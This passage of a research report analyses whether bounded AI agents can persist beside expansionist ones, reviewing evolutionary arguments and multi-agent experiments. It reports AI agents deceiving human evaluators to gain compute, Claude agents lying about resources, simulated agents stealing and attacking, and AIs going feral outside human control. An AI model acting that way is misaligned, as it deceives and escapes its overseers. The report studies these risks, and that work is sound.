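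Selection usually produces selfish creatures. The main exceptions involve helping relatives or returning favours, and Hendrycks doubts that either would protect people from AIs that surpass them at everything. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly constrained by morality. If he is right, bounded agents may not last, because an agent that stops growing tends to leave fewer copies than one that keeps growing.

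The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions without evolving selfishness. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and they place AI development towards the less Darwinian end. Developers make large, planned changes instead of small, random ones. They also borrow from competitors, which mixes lines of descent. Above all, people decide which systems to build and release.

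Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. An animal population goes feral when it escapes human control over its reproduction, and the same could happen to AIs. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money could be a grave danger.

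They think competition between companies need not produce dangerous AIs, because customers and regulators can favour safe products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its designers understand much less about how it works.

This reply weakens the case for expecting selfish AIs, but it gives less reason to expect that bounded agents will persist, because an expansionist agent need not be selfish or feral. A company that wants more revenue may keep copying the agent that earns the most, and so breed one that never stops growing even though the company controls every copy. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that breeders selected some fighting dogs for aggression. The traits that spread in a domesticated population therefore depend on what its breeders reward.

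They also discuss the objection that a selfish AI could hide its motives from the people choosing which systems to keep. They answer that the AI would already have to be selfish, which is what the objection is supposed to explain. For selfishness to build up gradually, designers would also have to miss it, or fail to select against it, for many generations.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a reason to doubt this answer. In his model, AIs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each design gets. Suppose a design's allocation is the sum of two parts that vary independently, one gained through real ability and the other through deceiving human evaluators. Under conditions that include a ceiling on the allocation, the population approaches the highest attainable level of both, even if no AI starts with a selfish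 motive.

The result depends on deception benefiting the agents that use it. If evaluators usually catch deception and cut the deceiver's allocation, selection disfavors deception, as Boudry and Friederich expect. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests instead of human judgement. Agents might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would have less to gain from fooling people.

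Foresight also affects how quickly a population changes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to their model of human repair, compares three ways for a population to adapt. Under Darwinian adaptation, each lineage keeps its behaviour, and the better-adapted lineage slowly becomes more common. Under Lamarckian adaptation, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed adaptation, they do all this and also try several variants of themselves, and an evaluator picks the best one for further learning.

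In the model, each individual chooses one of two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and only the individuals that chose it have offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. Suppose one action's success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The table shows roughly how many generations the population's average behaviour takes to move 90% of the way to the new optimum. The numbers are invented. Learning closes a fifth of the remaining gap in each generation, and an agent that directs its own changes first tries four variants, each closing up to half of the gap.

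| Way of adapting | One in 1,000 already adapted | One in a million already adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 50 | 85 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 11 |
| Agent-directed | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |

Exclusion takes longer when the better type starts out rare, a delay that Lo and Zhao call the "seed penalty". This penalty disappears once individuals can learn. Exclusion among agents could therefore happen faster than the time needed to build chips and power stations suggests, because running instances can change their design without waiting for new hardware.

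Some of this speed comes from assuming that learning and new variants always move behaviour in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, in which case more search takes the population to the wrong behaviour faster, even as its measured performance improves. Expansionists that redesigned themselves to score well on a poor measure might become worse at growing. Selection on real outcomes could eventually correct this, but perhaps slowly. Harris likewise finds no general guarantee that self-designing AIs become better at multiplying, since each program could design a successor worse than itself.

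### Types that keep their identity

A software update can turn a bounded agent into an expansionist one without shutting it down or taking any of its resources, whereas a wolf can kill a sheep but can't turn it into a wolf. The change doesn't have to be hostile. The owner of an agent that keeps one town's water records might tell it to find as many other towns to serve as it can.

Conversion acts as an extra loss for the bounded type. In the original one-resource example with a cap, the bounded type can grow at 0.29 a month beside expansionists and loses 0.2 a month. It can therefore recover from small numbers only if owners or attackers convert fewer than about 8.6% of its instances a month. If all the instances get their updates from one source, a single update could convert the whole type at once, whatever its growth rate.

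Developers could also use an update to turn expansionists into bounded agents, which would be much gentler than excluding them. The advantage goes to whoever controls the updates, so an assessor should find out who controls them for each type of agent and whether anyone else has to approve a change of goals.

Software can also preserve a goal more exactly than genes can preserve a trait. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate in complex cells of at most about one in ten billion per DNA base pair copied. A computer can do better by comparing each copied file with the original and discarding any copy that differs by even one bit. Even rare changes could add up over many generations. If one in a thousand bounded copies shifted towards growth in each generation (an invented rate), only 37% would still have the original goal after 1,000 generations.

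Harris calls a program locked if it produces only exact copies of itself. He proves that locked programs growing at close to the highest reachable rate eventually make up almost the whole population, provided that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy and there is a limit on how fast any program can multiply.

Locking therefore protects a bounded goal from drift, but rivals can still outgrow the agents that hold it. Suppose a locked bounded design replaces itself in each generation, while a locked expansionist design grows by 10%. If they start with equal numbers, the bounded design's share falls below 1% after 50 generations. Harris's result concerns shares of the population, so the number of bounded agents need not fall.

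A completely locked agent also can't respond when a rival becomes more frugal. A bounded agent would do best to keep its goal fixed and let its efficiency improve. That may be difficult in a trained model, because the same weights produce both its goals and its skills.

### Agreements between types

Unlike species, agents can negotiate agreements to limit their growth or leave certain resources alone. The population models described here don't include such agreements, and Harris lists communication and coalitions among the things his model leaves out.

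In the one-resource example, the improved expansionists, with an R* of 0.5, could grow to 99.5 units if they excluded the bounded type. To let 30 bounded units persist, they would have to stop at 69 and leave 1 unit of the resource unused. They would give up 30.5 units, so an agreement might require the bounded agents to offer something worth at least that much, or to find a guarantor who could impose the limit.

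We can also apply the invasion test to the agreement. If a few expansionists arrive that have not signed it, they find 1 unit of the resource unused. They grow at 1.0 × 1/3 = 0.33 a month and lose 0.2, so they increase. As soon as they start using that unit up, the bounded type can no longer replace its losses. An agreement between the existing agents is therefore not enough unless someone can enforce it against newcomers.

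An agent that signs an agreement may have different goals after its next update. Exact copying could help if each side could inspect the other's program and confirm that it was the one running. An agent whose program was locked could then make a promise that its later copies would also keep. But it is difficult to check what runs on someone else's hardware, and an agent could keep its promise while a separate program it had built did what the promise forbade.

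Agreements can also harm bounded agents. If rival expansionists made peace and divided the remaining resources between themselves, their weaker neighbours would lose the protection the rivalry gave them.

### Which checks to repeat

| Assumption | Does it fail for agents? | Which type gains? | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a limited resource leaves less for others | No, for power, chips and land | Neither | None |
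| Traits stay fixed | Yes, because agents can copy designs | The type that adopts improvements faster | Resource list, growth when rare and minimum needs |
| Fast growth comes at the expense of thrift or holding ground | Partly, because one improvement can help with both | Usually expansionists | Minimum needs and unclaimed resources |
| Growth slows as numbers rise, and invaders start rare | It may, if agents work better in groups or arrive in large numbers | The type that is already numerous or can start many instances at once | Growth when rare, from several starting sizes |
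| Nobody directs variation or selection | Yes, while people or agents choose the designs | Whichever type the selectors reward | Description of the agents and dependence on humans |
| A better design spreads slowly from a rare start | Yes, if existing instances can learn or update | The type that redesigns itself first | Minimum needs, and any estimate of how long exclusion would take |
| One type can't turn into another | Yes, though exact copying can protect a goal | The type favoured by whoever controls updates | Description of the agents and cost of defence |
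| Types can't make agreements | Yes | Bounded agents if someone enforces the terms, expansionists if they combine | Unclaimed resources, cost of defence, and share and loss |

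## What experiments with artificial populations have shown

Researchers can test some of these ideas by letting programs compete in a controlled environment. The oldest experiments use tiny programs that copy themselves and die, like bacteria. Recent ones use language models, which are closer to the agents people worry about, but the number of agents is usually fixed or can only fall.

### Self-copying programs in Avida

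Avida is a research platform in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (Chow, Wilke and colleagues, 2004) used it to test whether a single ancestral program would split into several coexisting types.

Each population contained 3,000 programs, and every new copy replaced one of them at random. A program could earn extra processor time, and so copy itself faster, by computing any of nine logic functions. Each function drew on its own resource, which flowed in at a fixed rate, so the reward shrank as more programs computed the same function. The ancestor could copy itself but could compute none of the nine functions. Chow and colleagues tried seven inflow rates, from 0.1 to 100,000 units per time step, and ran 25 populations at each.

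At an inflow of 10, the populations ended with about 3.5 types on average, and no population in the study exceeded six. At the lowest inflow, the rewards were too small to make up for the effort of computing the functions, so programs lived on the basic ration they all received. At the highest inflow, the type that copied itself fastest took over. According to *Evolved digital ecosystems* (Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues, 2013), Cooper and Ofria found in 2002 that unlimited resources also leave only one type.

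Limited resources allowed several types of program to coexist because a program that used a neglected resource had little competition for it. When resources were abundant, programs competed only for places in the population of 3,000, and the fastest copier won those places. Fast growers have a similar advantage in a boom, but Avida's fixed population size exaggerates it. One type can grow only by replacing another, so a type that loses share always falls in number too.

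Chow and colleagues also ran the invasion test on a population with six types. They switched off mutation and introduced each type in small numbers among the other five. All six recovered, and the population settled at the same balance each time. This is strong evidence of stable coexistence, though only for types that had evolved together in one population.

In *Speciation in Digital Organisms*, Chow (2005) then replaced 5% of an established community with a type from another population, and repeated this 350 times with different pairs of communities. No introduction eliminated more than one native type. When a native type did die out, it was more likely to be the one whose resource use most resembled the outsider's. Chow measured that resemblance by the angle between the two patterns of use, whose cosine is the niche overlap calculated earlier in this report. Overlap therefore helped predict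 which native type was most at risk, but it was less useful for explaining why an outsider failed, because an outsider might compete with several natives at once.

Olson and colleagues tested recovery from much larger losses. Halfway through long Avida runs, they removed programs at random until between one and 500 remained, with 100 runs for each size. Even populations cut to a single program ended with about as many types as undisturbed ones, which averaged 3.55 types. One program can't preserve several types, so its descendants must have evolved new ones. A market for AI agents might likewise recover its variety after a crash without regaining the bounded agents it once had.

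All the programs in these experiments kept copying themselves for as long as they could, with no level at which they would stop. The results therefore show how expansionist types can divide resources among themselves, but not whether a bounded type could persist beside them.

### Does competition push learners apart?

AI agents can change their behaviour without dying, so competition might move them into separate niches instead of eliminating some of them. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) tested this with simple learning programs that made predictions from six kinds of real data, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and New York traffic. Each kind of data switched between four conditions (six for traffic), such as rising and falling markets. In each round, every learner chose a prediction method, and only the one with the best result learned from it. Winning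 also strengthened that learner's preference for the current condition.

Li measured specialisation on a scale from 0, for a learner with no preference, to 1, for a learner devoted to one condition. The average was 0.75 when learners got a bonus for winning in their preferred condition. Without the bonus it was still above 0.30, compared with about 0.13 for random behaviour. With four conditions to choose from, a learner that scores 0.75 has about 93% of its preference on one condition, if the rest is spread evenly over the other three. A score of 0.30 means about 68%, and 0.13 about 53%.

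Li concludes that competition alone can produce specialists. The result without the bonus supports this, but the competition was unusually harsh because only the winner learned. Li argues that this rule is necessary, since learners would hedge across several conditions under softer competition. Most agents that sell their services would face softer competition, because a customer may pay for work that is merely good enough.

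The index measures how specialised each learner is, not whether the learners differ from one another. Ten learners that specialised in the same condition would each score 1, as Li acknowledges. The learners also couldn't die out or multiply, so the experiment can't show whether specialising helps a weaker type survive.

### Agents that share one resource

Li's learners competed to win rounds, not for a resource that could run out. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), the physicist Neil Johnson had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. He ran the agents on six small language models, using one model for two agents.

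In each round, the models received counts of how many agents had recently tried to use the resource and predicted how many would try next. A separate program used each prediction and the resource's capacity to set the probability that an agent would try. Each agent also had a setting that made it either follow its model's prediction or act against it. Agents gained a point for using the resource when there was enough room or for staying away when there was not, and lost a point otherwise.

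Johnson compared a simple population with populations of different models that adjusted their settings through experience, using 20 runs of 500 rounds for each capacity of the resource. The more sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the simple one when it had room for fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it had room for more. They hardly ever overloaded it when there was plenty of room. This reversal occurred at about the same ratio of capacity to population with 11 agents as with 15.

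However, the simple population had an unfair advantage because its behavior depended on two figures the other agents didn't know. Each simple agent tried to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. Seven such agents would overload a resource with room for two in about 32% of rounds. So under scarcity, Johnson was comparing learning agents with random agents already set to a sensible rate. The finding is still a useful warning that better learning doesn't guarantee better sharing. Johnson also cites a test by Mori and others in which larger commercial models did worse at the same game than smaller ones.

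Johnson reports that some individuals did very well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their predictions and could form groups won 84% of the time, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. But an agent also won if it stayed away when the resource was overloaded. These agents could have won by using the resource in at most 8.5% of rounds, so they must have won by staying away in at least three quarters of all rounds. Their win rate is therefore not evidence that aggressive agents capture a scarce resource. The agents also did not need the resource to survive and could not hoard it.

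Diversity may also protect a population from attack, since agents that share a design can perform well and still all fall to the same attack. *The Clone Game*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examines this in six simple games. A learning method that rewarded unusual behaviour reduced the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 47%, while keeping 94% of the benefit the agents got with a standard method. The games had fixed rules and the attacks exploited agents' choices in them, so we can infer little from the exact percentages about attacks on real software.

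### Simulated societies of language models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Emergence AI, describes five simulated towns, each inhabited by ten language-model agents. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same roles and rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. The agents had to keep earning energy to stay alive, and they could vote to remove one another or to create new agents. Each run lasted up to 15 days.

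| Town | Agents left from 10 | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, after about 7 days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 |

The lower crime figure for the mixed town comes from the breakdown by agent in the paper by Akkil and colleagues. The other crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's public account. Neither source explains why the two figures for the mixed town differ.

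The company claims that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, "adopted coercive tactics" such as intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The paper's figures give this little support. The two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The count covers assault, theft and arson but not intimidation, so it can't show whether the Claude agents intimidated others.

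Grok agents showed a larger difference in the other direction, committing crimes in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. That may be right, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten crimes.

Akkil and colleagues also suggest that crime in the mixed town levelled off because the agents developed some restraint or because the behaviour had come to a natural end. A simpler explanation, based on the company's account, is that seven of the ten agents died. One of them was Mira, a Gemini agent that had committed 102 of the 237 crimes and cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

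Order and survival were less closely linked than some coverage implied. All ten agents in the Gemini town survived even though it had the most crime. Fortune (2026) was still right that only the Claude town kept both order and its whole population. Akkil and colleagues also checked agents' statements against their accounts and confirmed 18 cases in which Claude agents deceived others about resources, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent asked others for credits and said it had none left when it still had some. An assessor should therefore measure a bounded agent's needs instead of relying on what the agent reports.

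These towns do not show which model would displace another. The invasion test requires a type that can grow, but no town gained any agents, so populations could only fall. In the mixed town, the agents approved a newcomer, but it never appeared. The published figures also describe only one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs had similar overall outcomes but different numbers, and they don't present the results as a ranking of models.

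### Agents that can reproduce

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied language-model agents that could reproduce. They based the experiment on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. They placed the language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid with patches of energy. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and producing a copy used 150. Agents that ran out of energy died. Masumori and Ikegami described the world and the possible actions to the agents but did not tell them to survive or reproduce.

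When food was plentiful, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially for 200 steps. Most agents reproduced as soon as they had about 150 units, while some saved much more first. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test on only one cheap model because running so many agents was expensive, and they capped later populations at 60.

Under that cap, GPT-4.1-mini agents looked bounded and GPT-4o agents looked expansionist. The GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population could not grow any further, while the GPT-4o agents kept exploring. But the GPT-4.1-mini agents also tried to reproduce often and shared little, so they may have been saving energy rather than satisfied. Calling them bounded could therefore mistake frugal expansionists for bounded agents. The two models also appear to have lived in separate populations, so they would not have competed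 with each other.

Behaviour under scarcity depended on the wording of the instructions. Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the instructions called the situation a game. Neither of the two Claude models attacked under either wording. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and wording. With so few trials, the differences between models may not be reliable. The effect of the word "game" also makes it less clear whether agents would behave the same way with real resources.

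### An experiment on bounded and expansionist goals

None of the studies reported here gives some agents a satiable goal and others an open-ended one, then compares how they do when they share resources and when they use separate ones. An experiment could do this with existing language models. The numbers below are invented, and a pilot study would have to adjust them.

The bounded and expansionist agents would use the same model, so that neither type was more capable. Each bounded agent would want to keep one set of records up to date, and the bounded population would stop growing at 20 instances. Expansionists would want as many instances as possible. Before any competition, the researchers should run each type alone with plenty of resources and check that the bounded population stops at 20.

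The agents would live by doing paid jobs of four kinds, A, B, C and D, with 50 jobs of each kind a day. Changing which kinds the expansionists can do would change how much their jobs overlap with those of the bounded agents, without changing how much work each type could find alone.

| Starting overlap | Bounded agents can do | Expansionists can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A and B | C and D |
| 0.5 | A and B | B and C |
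| 1 | A and B | A and B |

Each instance would need the pay from two jobs a day to keep running, or from one job if it used a more frugal method. The researchers would shut down 5% of instances at random each day, and starting a new one would take the pay from ten jobs. Neither type would have a guaranteed place, and only the supply of jobs would limit the expansionists. The bounded agents would begin with the frugal method in half the runs, and the expansionists would in the other half, so that the researchers could separate the effect of a goal from the effect of needing less.

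For each combination, the researchers would let one type settle alone, introduce five instances of the other, and then repeat the test with the roles reversed. They would run every test with copying off and with copying on. With copying on, an agent could adopt another's working method, including the skill to do a different kind of job, but would keep its own goal. This makes 24 combinations or, at 20 runs each, 480 runs in total. Some extra runs should introduce 15 instances instead of five, in case a type does better in larger groups. That would still leave the bounded agents room to grow before their limit of 20.

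Under complete overlap, the earlier theory predicts that 100 jobs a day would support 40 expansionists without the frugal method, because each needs 2.5 jobs a day, including the work needed to replace instances. If newcomers find work as easily as residents do, each frugal bounded instance would also get about 2.5 jobs a day. It needs only 1.5, so the bounded group should grow by about 10% a day at first. If the expansionists copy the frugal method, their numbers should rise to about 67, leaving each bounded newcomer only 1.5 jobs a day. The bounded group would then stay the same size on average and could easily disappear by chance.

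With an overlap of 0 and copying off, both types should persist. If the bounded agents still die out, the set-up is faulty or something other than competition for jobs is harming them. Runs that start with an overlap of 0 or 0.5 and allow copying are probably the most informative, because expansionists could then learn to do job A and remove the separation that protects the bounded agents.

| Result | What it would support |
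|---|---|
| Each type grows when rare at overlaps of 0.5 and 1, with copying on and whichever type starts out frugal | Coexistence, even without separate resources or fixed designs |
| Rare bounded agents recover only with copying off | Coexistence that depends on keeping designs apart |
| Rare bounded agents shrink at an overlap of 0.5, with copying off and the frugal method on their side | Displacement, even where some resources are separate |
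| Expansionists fill an initially separate niche and bounded agents disappear | Displacement through copying |
| Bounded agents keep growing past 20 instances | Neither side, but it would suggest that the satiable goal did not hold |
| The expansionists' share rises while all 20 bounded instances keep working | Coexistence with a relative loss but no absolute one |

The researchers should state in advance how long a type must last to count as persisting, and report the number of bounded instances as well as whether any survive. They should also try several wordings of each goal, given how much one word changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Attacks and theft should be impossible in the first runs, so that these test only competition for jobs. Later runs could allow both and measure how much of their resources the bounded agents use for defence.
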